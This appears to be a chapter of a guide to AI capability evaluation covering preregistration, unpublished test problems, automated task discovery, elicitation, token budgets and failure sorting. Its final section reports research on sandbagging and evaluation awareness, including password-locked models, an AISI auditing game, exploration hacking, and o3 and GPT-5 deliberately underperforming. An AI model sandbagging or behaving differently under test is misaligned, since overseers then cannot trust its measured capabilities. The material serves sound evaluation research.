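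Kapoor and colleagues sorted the help they gave in a similar way. The agent needed five interventions. They attributed four to Apple's requirements or faults in their own set-up, and one to the agent, which couldn't find login details it had already received. They had told the agent that they would count unnecessary requests for help but that it could freely hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs. They feared that without that instruction it might have avoided asking for help when it should have.

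A stopping rule has to define failure as well as success. Without such a rule, evaluators can keep adjusting the scaffold until a run works and then describe only that run, or stop when the result happens to look good. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults and found that new features often broke old ones. Evaluators could make that a sensible stopping rule by writing it down before the run, for example as a set number of days without a net gain in tests passed.

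Preregistration means making a dated record of these decisions before seeing any results. It stops researchers from quietly replacing a disappointing measure of success with a more flattering one, which is why medical researchers register clinical trials. For a capability probe, the process could work as follows.

1. Hold the dry runs, and repair the scaffold. Neither of Kapoor and colleagues' dry runs touched Apple's submission system, so they could fix faults without rehearsing the part they most wanted to test.
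2. Write down the claim, the exact model and scaffold, the four decisions, who will grade the result, and what outcome would count against the claim.
3. Deposit the plan somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow silent changes.
4. Carry out the run, and report the result against the plan. List every departure from it, with the reason.

Surprises are a large part of the value of an open-ended probe, so evaluators should report them even if they fall outside the plan, but label them as unplanned. Partway through the App Store run, for example, the agent changed how it checked for Apple's reply without being asked, and reduced its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A finding like this suggests something to test next.

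If evaluators publish a plan in advance, an agent may read it before the run, and the task may no longer be unfamiliar. Kapoor and colleagues expect future agents to come across descriptions of their experiments online. Evaluators can avoid this by first depositing an encrypted copy of the plan, which records the date without revealing the contents, and publishing the readable version after the run.

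### Questions with no published answer

Evaluators also have to consider contamination when choosing a task. The compiler agents had no internet access, but Lattner found that the compiler's design closely followed GCC and LLVM, two established compilers whose code was clearly in the training data. This makes the compiler weaker evidence that agents could build something without existing examples to follow, though it is no less useful. To test that ability, evaluators need questions whose answers nobody has published.

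In *First Proof* (2026), the mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one, with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers encrypted and made them readable about a week later, on 13 February 2026.

The researchers couldn't completely rule out contamination, because they had tried about 20 questions on commercial models to choose the final ten. They switched off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They also accepted that nobody could reuse the questions after their release.

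The best public systems struggled with many of the questions in the mathematicians' own tests, which allowed one attempt at each. The mathematicians expected that they could have got better answers by continuing the conversations, so these tests didn't measure the best the systems could do. Anyone could then try the questions for a week, but nobody verified how much help people had given their systems, and the organisers didn't grade the answers. The first round therefore produced useful experience but no formal score.

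The second round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was much stricter. It collected ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. They also preregistered a statement about each problem, describing the argument's novelty and strategy and how difficult the problem had been. These statements make it harder to decide afterwards that a problem must have been easy because a machine solved it.

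The organisers ran all the tests themselves on cloud machines they rented. They accepted only public models and scaffolds that relied on them. They allowed one attempt, with no human interaction, a 24-hour time limit and no token limit. Four systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and scaffolds from UCLA, Princeton and a joint team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University.

Thirty mathematicians then refereed the solutions, which were labeled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had produced them. At least two referees read each solution. They could rate it "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject", and either of the top two ratings counted as a pass.

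The systems produced 39 solutions, and a technical fault prevented a 40th. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. On two more, the best attempt needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. One system solved a problem about equations with random terms by a new method that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

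Each of the seven passes means that at least one of four public systems could solve that problem. This is a best-case figure for the four combined, so any one system may have solved fewer than seven. It also doesn't measure reliability, because each system had only one attempt at each problem.

The result also doesn't mean that AI could solve 70% of the questions in a typical mathematician's work. Before the test, contributors tried the candidate problems on several strong models for up to 30 minutes each, and those models solved none of the final ten. The organisers also dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work. This selection probably made the set harder than an ordinary sample of those questions. But the test covered only proving clearly stated claims. The organisers consider finding good questions and developing new concepts at least as important, and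 had no concrete proposal for testing either.

An unpublished problem may still closely resemble a published one. One of the ten was analogous to a problem its contributor had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof, and several solutions reused the earlier paper's terms and labels without citing it. Adapting a proof to a new setting is a real mathematical ability, but it is different from finding a new method. Evaluators who want to test whether a system can find new methods should search for closely related published results as well as for the answer itself.

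First Proof had accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's model was one of those tested. Anonymous grading reduces the concern about a conflict of interest, as does the publication of the solutions, referee reports and logs, which lets outsiders check the grades. The results describe public systems at the end of May 2026, and the organisers planned a third batch for August to October.

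The main difficulty with this method is finding enough questions. The First Proof mathematicians estimate that a typical colleague might create and solve only a few suitable ones a year. The same shortage limits shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its answer.

### Letting a model invent the tests

A language model can write new tasks far faster than experts can. It may also think of abilities or weaknesses that a human tester would not have looked for. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a system in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. The system repeats five steps:

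1. **Archive.** The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks, which begins with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. The scientist sees a random selection from it.
2. **Proposal.** The scientist writes a new family of related tasks as computer code, including the instructions and a method of scoring. It looks for mistakes, checks how easily the subject copes and adjusts the difficulty.
3. **Novelty filter.** Software finds the most similar tasks in the archive by comparing numerical representations of their text. The scientist then discards the proposal unless it considers it "interestingly new" beside them.
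4. **Test.** The subject attempts the tasks, reasoning step by step.
5. **Scoring.** Code checks any answer that has a single correct form, and GPT-4o judges the others. The archive then lists the task as a capability if the subject solved it consistently, or as a failure if the subject consistently failed.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, as both scientist and subject. After 5,000 rounds, the system had kept 1,330 tasks, which fell into 25 clusters such as puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Each task cost about $0.10 to create. About a fifth of proposals were still passing the novelty filter at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

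Some results were surprising at the time. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, in a version that Lu and colleagues couldn't find online. But it failed a task that involved reversing the words of a sentence, capitalising each one and replacing "dog" with "cat", because it didn't replace "dog". These findings concern an old model, but the method's error rates still help show how far to trust such a system.

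Reviewers recruited online by Lu and colleagues judged 92.2% of the tasks they checked to be clear and valid. If the same rate holds for the whole archive, about 104 of its 1,330 tasks were invalid. These are probably not spread evenly between the subject's successes and failures. A confusing or impossible task usually makes the subject fail, so many of the invalid tasks may be among its apparent weaknesses. If, for example, the archive listed 300 failures and all 104 invalid tasks were among them, more than a third of the subject's apparent weaknesses would be faults in the test.

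The same people also judged whether the subject's answers were correct, which gave Lu and colleagues a check on the automatic scoring. They measured agreement with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of answers passed by the automatic scoring that people also accepted, and R is the share of answers accepted by people that the automatic scoring also passed. F1 was 0.86, where 1 would mean that people and the automatic scoring passed exactly the same answers.

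The automatic scoring was also slightly lenient, passing wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. Its precision was therefore lower than its recall, and since F1 (0.86) always lies between the two, precision was below 0.86. This means people rejected more than 14% of the answers it had passed, which is reason enough to check a list of newly discovered abilities.

Human raters and the automatic scoring agreed less on tasks that people rated very difficult, which often give the most interesting results when testing the limits of a model's ability. The human raters may also have made mistakes on these tasks, so the survey can't fully explain the disagreement. Experts would have to grade a sample of the answers to find out how often the automatic scoring was wrong.

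The choice of scientist also affects what the system finds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented tasks for GPT-4o, the system kept 2,873 of them, in 46 clusters. They covered many of the same topics as the tasks GPT-4o had invented for itself, but included many more unusual and interdisciplinary ones. In one task, GPT-4o had to produce a cipher that used the names of colours, but it used animals instead. GPT-4o's own search had not produced tasks like this, so a model that tests only itself can miss weaknesses that another model would find. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists for this reason.

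Even several models may share the same gaps. If none of them has learned an idea, they are unlikely to propose a task that depends on it or to recognise a correct answer that uses it. If one model writes the question, answers it and judges the answer, a single misconception can affect all three steps, and the system would then record a mistake as an ability. The novelty filter doesn't help, because it compares a task only with others in the archive. A task can be new to the archive and still be trivial or of no interest to anyone.

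The 2025 system was also limited to single text exchanges, so it could not have discovered whether a model could run a shop or write a compiler over two weeks. Those abilities appear only when an agent uses tools and deals with the consequences of its earlier actions. Lu and colleagues proposed extending the method to agents and recommended it as a supplement to other tests, not a replacement.

The method is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test next. An evaluator can pick a surprising result, check that the task makes sense, grade the answer independently and try several variations. If the result holds up, they can decide whether to test the model's best performance, its reliability or how it performs in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues expected stronger reasoning models to be better scientists. But such models would probably also invent harder tasks, so the method would rely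 more on automatic scoring on the kind of task where it agreed least with people.

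## Drawing out the model's best performance

After choosing a task, evaluators must decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the work after training that brings out a model's best performance. A first attempt at default settings often understates a model's ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would have.

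### What evaluators can change

| Means | What it changes | A problem it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions and background information | The model misreads the task or lacks a basic fact |
| Tools | What the model can do besides writing text, such as running code | The model can't act, or can't check its work |
| Scaffold | How the software runs the loop, stores notes and returns results | The agent loses information or sends badly formed commands |
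| Reasoning effort | How much the model reasons before each step | The model acts hastily |
| Token budget | How much text the model may read and write in the whole run | The run ends before the agent has finished |
| Repeated attempts | How many tries the model gets, in one run or from a fresh start | One wrong turn or bad luck decides the result |
| Several agents | Who does which part, and who checks it | One agent overlooks its own mistakes |
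| Fine-tuning | The model itself, through further training | The model has a habit of refusing or giving up early |

Prompts and tools are usually the easiest to change, but adding more of them doesn't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the web company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

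The evidence is mixed on how much scaffolds affect a model's score. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a study of the public SWE-bench leaderboard, the same model's scores under different scaffolds had a median range of 15.6 percentage points. But different teams had built those scaffolds with different amounts of effort, and even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison of three models, each under the same three scaffolds. For two of the models, the scaffold hardly affected accuracy. The third did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse under one scaffold than under the other two. One model, Kimi K3, also used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold (2.6 million) as under another (1.3 million).

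*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. This matters more for an open-ended probe than for a benchmark, because a probe with only one task has no others to offset an unlucky choice of scaffold. Anyone making a claim about the model itself should therefore try more than one scaffold.

Reasoning effort applies to each step, while the token budget applies to the whole run, so raising the effort can make the budget run out sooner. A large budget also needs a scaffold that can use it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run in its main experiment, far more than a model can take in at once. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by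 the model.

A model can make repeated attempts within one run, by revising its answer, or in separate runs that start afresh. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the ten short runs raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with the short runs. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, but fresh starts also helped little on the software tasks. For a long task in which each step builds on earlier ones, one long run is probably the better use of a limited budget.

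Several agents can divide the work, as the compiler agents did, or criticise one another's answers. But they use more tokens, so a comparison with a single agent is fair only if that agent can use the same total number of tokens.

Fine-tuning goes further than other methods because it changes the model itself. An evaluator might use it to teach a model to follow instructions and use tools properly. It is appropriate when evaluators are worried about someone who could also retrain the model, for example after stealing it. Fine-tuning also makes it harder for a model to deliberately underperform. But the results don't show what ordinary users would get from the released product.

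### Sorting failures

Elicitation could continue indefinitely, so evaluators need to decide which failures deserve more work. Much current practice follows a procedure published in March 2024 by METR, a research non-profit that assesses whether advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Evaluators use one set of tasks to develop the agent and another to run the final test. After some basic elicitation, they read the failed runs and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

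Suppose an agent has to recover files from a disk, using a written description of how the disk stores them. It might fail in any of these ways:

- Spurious failure: a bug in the scaffold cuts off half the description, so the agent never learns where to look. The evaluator repairs the bug and repeats the run, even if the failure appeared in the final test.
- Real failure: the agent gets the full description but misunderstands how the disk records a file's location. There is no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to improve this on the development tasks, but lets the failure stand if it appears in the final test.
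- Tradeoff: the agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to check less would help here but might cause careless mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator can treat the failure as spurious, or look for a good balance on the development tasks and let any remaining failures in the final test stand.

The main test for a spurious failure is whether the same fix would work on almost any set of tasks. An attentive non-expert should also be able to notice and correct the bad habit behind it. Telling every agent today's date passes the main test, but explaining a difficult point about one disk format doesn't.

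METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed experimentally that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

Later in 2024, METR tried part of the method on GPT-4o. Reviewers identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. It then selected ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one followed from the earlier reasoning, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent began repeating itself.

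The procedure allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success, and this experiment shows a weakness in that approach. If the 40% rescue rate held for all 78 spurious failures, about 31 would have become successes, so counting all 78 would have overstated the total by about 47. Ten hand-picked runs can't establish the true rate, but repairing the fault and finishing the run is safer than assuming the agent would have succeeded.

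METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method can overestimate ability if evaluators wrongly call failures spurious. The method can also underestimate ability, because a limitation that training could easily remove may not appear as a distinct failure that people can correct. It is slow because people have to find and correct the failures.

### Keeping the final test separate

In July 2025 AISI described the checklist its researchers use for elicitation. They establish a baseline, run a small pilot study, and keep information about the final test out of their preparations. They also record changes that didn't help, so colleagues don't repeat the work. AISI considers elicitation partly a craft and treats its advice on the more intuitive parts as provisional.

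AISI also considers how well different people who might misuse a model could elicit its capabilities. A well-funded group may be able to build a system of several agents, while a beginner may only be able to improve the prompt. To know what both could do, an evaluator needs results at more than one level of elicitation.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, a guide for independent evaluators. It covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another model grades the answers. It excludes tests of agents and open-world evaluations, although the network notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. The guide is therefore not a complete protocol for open-ended probes, but its rule on separating data is useful for any test with enough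 items.

The network recommends three sets with no items in common: an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, and an evaluation set of 20–30%. For a 100-item test, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Put 4 items in the exploratory set, 72 in the tuning set and 24 in the evaluation set, and record how the items were allocated.
2. Use the 4 exploratory items to read the model's answers closely and find obvious faults.
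3. Use the 72 tuning items to compare prompts, effort settings and other choices, and record every change and its effect.
4. Fix the settings, run the 24 evaluation items for the first time, and report that score.

The separation matters because trying many settings on the same questions inflates the best score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%. On 72 items, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points. If the 20 results were independent, the best score would average about 61%. The winning prompt's expected score on the 24 unseen items would still be 50%. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because all the prompts are tested on the same questions.

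The drawback is that the final score is less precise. Each of the 24 items is worth about 4 percentage points, and chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 10 points. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of items in each set matters more than its share of the total. A test with thousands of items doesn't need 70% of them for tuning.

This method doesn't work for a single long task, because there is no other task to hold back for the final test. An evaluator who keeps improving the scaffold on that task is tuning it to the test itself. Dividing the task into stages rarely helps, since later stages depend on earlier ones and the stage of most interest may occur only once.

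Dry runs can partly replace the tuning set. The evaluator runs the same model, tools and scaffold on a shorter or related task, fixes any faults, and then leaves the set-up unchanged for the real run. Kapoor and colleagues did this for the App Store test, but their dry runs couldn't show how the agent would behave while waiting for Apple's decision. A short rehearsal can also miss problems that build up over days, such as an agent's notes becoming misleading.

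Even after good dry runs, a single success may be partly due to luck or to a scaffold that happens to suit the task. If the budget allows, the evaluator can try the unchanged set-up on another long task. A second success makes it less likely that the evaluator accidentally fitted the set-up to the first task.

### Budgets and claimed ceilings

Until recently, giving an agent a larger token budget often made little difference because the agent would get stuck and not recover. That changed for cyber tasks with models released from about November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests run alongside the AI security company Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens per attempt to the maximum of 50 million.

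Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

S(T) ≈ a + b log₂ T.

S is the success rate, T is the number of tokens allowed per attempt, a is a constant, and b is the gain from each doubling of T. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the same gain after that would take another 100 million. The trend must eventually flatten, since success can't exceed 100%, but the formula doesn't show where.

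At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. The expense comes from repeating many tasks many times, which a single-task probe avoids.

A claimed ceiling therefore needs a stated budget and evidence that performance had stopped rising at that budget. If performance was still rising, the score is only a lower bound. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 follow-up from AISI, found that the budget also changed the estimated time horizon, defined here as the human completion time of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Someone who saw only the smaller test might conclude that a full day's work was far beyond these models.

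The token limit especially affects longer tasks because they need more tokens. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released up to February 2026 on this attack and another on an industrial control system, and found no plateau in performance within the budgets tested.

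Other kinds of task gain much less. McFadyen and colleagues compared results at commonly published budgets with results at much larger ones, averaging over six models:

| Test | Budget, in tokens per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
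| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

Budget still matters for software tests, despite the small gains there. Commonly used budgets for these tests were already large, and AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, had flattened even at small budgets. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

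To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and convert the gain to a rate:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60.0% to 60.2% over the last doubling of tokens, g is about 0.7, which counts as weak. With only a few runs, though, a change that small could easily be chance.

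The scaffold can also cause a flat curve. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended this way, with tokens left over. Raising the token limit would not have helped those runs, but a prompt or scaffold that led the model to try a new approach might have.

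A model can also waste a large budget. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one with the same model and scaffold. Irregular therefore proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

For example, suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at each of three spending limits, and every attempt uses its full allowance. One attempt succeeds at $2, six succeed at $10 and seven succeed at $30. The cost per success is then $40, about $33 and about $86. The $10 limit is the best choice for estimating what the task would cost in practice. But if the $30 runs solved a problem that none of the cheaper runs did, an evaluator looking for early signs of a new ability should report that result too.

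### Too little help and too much

An evaluator who does little elicitation may conclude that a model is weak when the set-up is at fault. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecast of agents' abilities that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified at 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The model is old, but the gap was large enough to change whether it appeared able to do most of the tasks.

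The opposite mistake is to give help so specific that the evaluator has solved part of the task. For example, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that an official scaffold for τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, loaded worked examples that overlapped with the test set. Success with that scaffold could reflect copying, but someone who saw only the score might credit good elicitation.

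Evaluators can check whether the same help, unchanged, would make sense on other tasks of the same kind. "Run the program before submitting it" passes this check, but "The error is in the third file" fails because finding the error is the task. Carlini's GCC-based test for the compiler agents is harder to classify, because the same idea would work on other compilers but came from an expert.

Telling a model whether its answer is correct can also help it too much. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised performance by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by 9.3 points when they weren't. Such feedback is realistic for code or formal proofs, which a program can check, but much less so for an open research question, where nobody knows the answer yet.

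Even without giving feedback, the evaluator may raise the model's score by choosing among its answers. McFadyen and colleagues normally counted a run's best submission. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most tests, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The best submission shows that the model could produce a good answer, but a user without an answer key might not know which submission to use.

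When evaluators disagree about whether some help is acceptable, they can learn the most by running the task both with and without it. If the agent succeeds only with the help, they should name that help when they claim the capability. With only a few runs, the difference may be due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing the scaffold changed one model's result by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but repeating another model's test with the same scaffold and settings changed its result by 2.

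### When to stop

Under METR's 2024 procedure, evaluators stop working on the development tasks only after they have dealt with all spurious failures. They must also have addressed every major type of failure, or the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. After the final test, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

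Evaluators running an open-ended probe can combine this rule with the evidence on budgets. They can reasonably stop when the known spurious failures are gone, a larger budget no longer gets the agent further, and several different changes to the prompt or scaffold have failed to help. A fixed deadline is also a legitimate reason to stop, but reaching it is not evidence that the model has reached its limit.

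METR ran into this problem in 2024 with OpenAI's o1 models, which were among the first trained to reason at length before answering. According to the *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and a later o1-preview on 3 September. Testing ended on 9 September, so METR had the later version for about six days.

With a basic scaffold, the o1 models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview did worse than the best public models. But the o1 models seemed better than those models at making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. METR therefore adapted the scaffold so that the o1 models advised other models. It also had the o1-preview agent choose among several possible actions at each step. The resulting agents performed about as well as a standard-scaffold agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public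 model METR had tested. The changes made for o1-preview had smaller, mixed effects on other models.

This was good evidence that agents built with the o1 models could match the best public model on METR's tasks, but it did little to show that they couldn't do better. A small amount of work on the scaffold had just produced a large improvement, and METR believed that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limitations. METR therefore reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

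With more time, METR might have fixed those failures and seen whether performance levelled off. Even then, its result might not have been a ceiling for the released model, because OpenAI was still changing the model. In OpenAI's own tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges, and the final version solved 43.0%. Evaluators who run out of time should report their best result as a lower bound for the version they tested, list the failures they think are fixable, and say what they would have tried next.

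## Models that hold back or recognise a test

Better tools and larger budgets help only if a model uses them to do its best. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test is sandbagging. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

Suppose an agent has to find a security flaw in a program and reports that there isn't one. If the flaw exists, there are at least four possible explanations.

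| Explanation | What the log may show | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | Genuine attempts that go wrong | Thorough elicitation makes no difference |
| The model refuses | An open refusal, or an agent that stops without explanation | A version with fewer safeguards attempts the task |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Reasoning about the cost of a high score, or nothing unusual | Performance jumps after training on a correct example |
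| The model acts differently because it recognises a test | Remarks about a grader or a simulation, or nothing unusual | The result changes when the task looks less like a test |

These explanations can overlap, since a model may sandbag because it has recognised a test. A model can also do badly with no sign that this is deliberate. For example, some older models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

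Sandbagging is especially hard to establish because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, it means performing below a level of capability that the evaluator may not know. One solution, used in that paper, is to compare the model's performance on a data-analysis question with and without a note warning that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its capabilities. If the model does worse with the note, it could have done better. But this works only if the model responds to the consequence in the warning, and in this experiment the model also had instructions to underperform covertly.

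Multiple-choice tests allow another check, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows from clinical psychology. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right, give or take about 4. A score of 10 would suggest that they knew many of the answers and avoided them. However, small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, which can produce a score close to chance. Open-ended tasks have no chance score, so this check doesn't apply to them.

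### Hiding an ability on purpose

To test whether elicitation can uncover a hidden ability, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

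The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a small size even in 2024. The tasks were 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 explanations of faulty code and 15,439 multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, though the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

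The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. With examples from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their own hidden level. This is a problem for testing frontier models, because evaluators may have no correct examples for tasks beyond human experts.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no examples. The training recovered most of the performance on programming and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's visible attempts were so poor that there were few correct answers to reinforce.

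A password is also a simple lock, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made a model's hidden ability harder to recover by changing the model's internal processing as well as its answers. Prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. An evaluator who can only prompt a model therefore has much weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than one who can also fine-tune it.

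### The AISI audit

Recovering an ability through training doesn't show whether the model was sandbagging, because the same training may also improve an honest model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could tell sandbagging models from honest ones. AISI led the exercise, in which a red team prepared five models. Two, codenamed Cedar and Oak, sandbagged on at least one test. The other three were benign, but two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

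In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read logs, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment, although Cedar was sandbagging on many of the tests.

One false alarm shows how expectations can distort the way people read a log. The benign model Yew was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected more from it and found it suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

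In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. After fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct example, the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But it lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%, because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges where Oak was underperforming. Its final verdicts were correct for two of the five models. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

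Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training would have greatly overstated how much ability Oak was hiding. Training also raised one benign model's score on graduate-level science questions by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training to remove possible sandbagging, but consider it less reliable for detecting sandbagging.

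The method is harder to use in an open-ended probe. The exercise included noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against an opponent that always played the same way, and most models came close to a perfect score after training because the example contained the winning moves. If a probe has only one task, an example of that task could also give away the solution. Training on a different task avoids this, but didn't work against sandbagging confined to one kind of task. The exercise used only tests with clear correct answers, and Taylor and colleagues think sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks.

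*Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies a weakness in reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce good actions that the model sometimes takes. The researchers trained reasoning models to underperform deliberately, and these models resisted attempts to recover their abilities with reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues' more encouraging results may therefore not hold for a model that strategically avoids good actions.

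*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) instead looks for the parts of a model involved in hiding an ability. Supplying the opening words of the locked model's response partly recovers the ability, and the researchers compare the model's processing with and without those words. This requires no password or correct examples, but it does require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

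### How often frontier models sandbag

In all these experiments, researchers built the sandbagging in, so the results don't show how often it happens otherwise. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quotes a case from research by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". It also cites a case from the same research in which o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. The score alone would not have revealed that reasoning.

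Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Overall, GPT-5 showed deceptive tendencies less often than o3. Apollo also found that goals in the model's instructions strongly affected this behaviour. Tests that give a model a strong goal and a reason to underperform therefore can't show how often it sandbags in an ordinary capability test.

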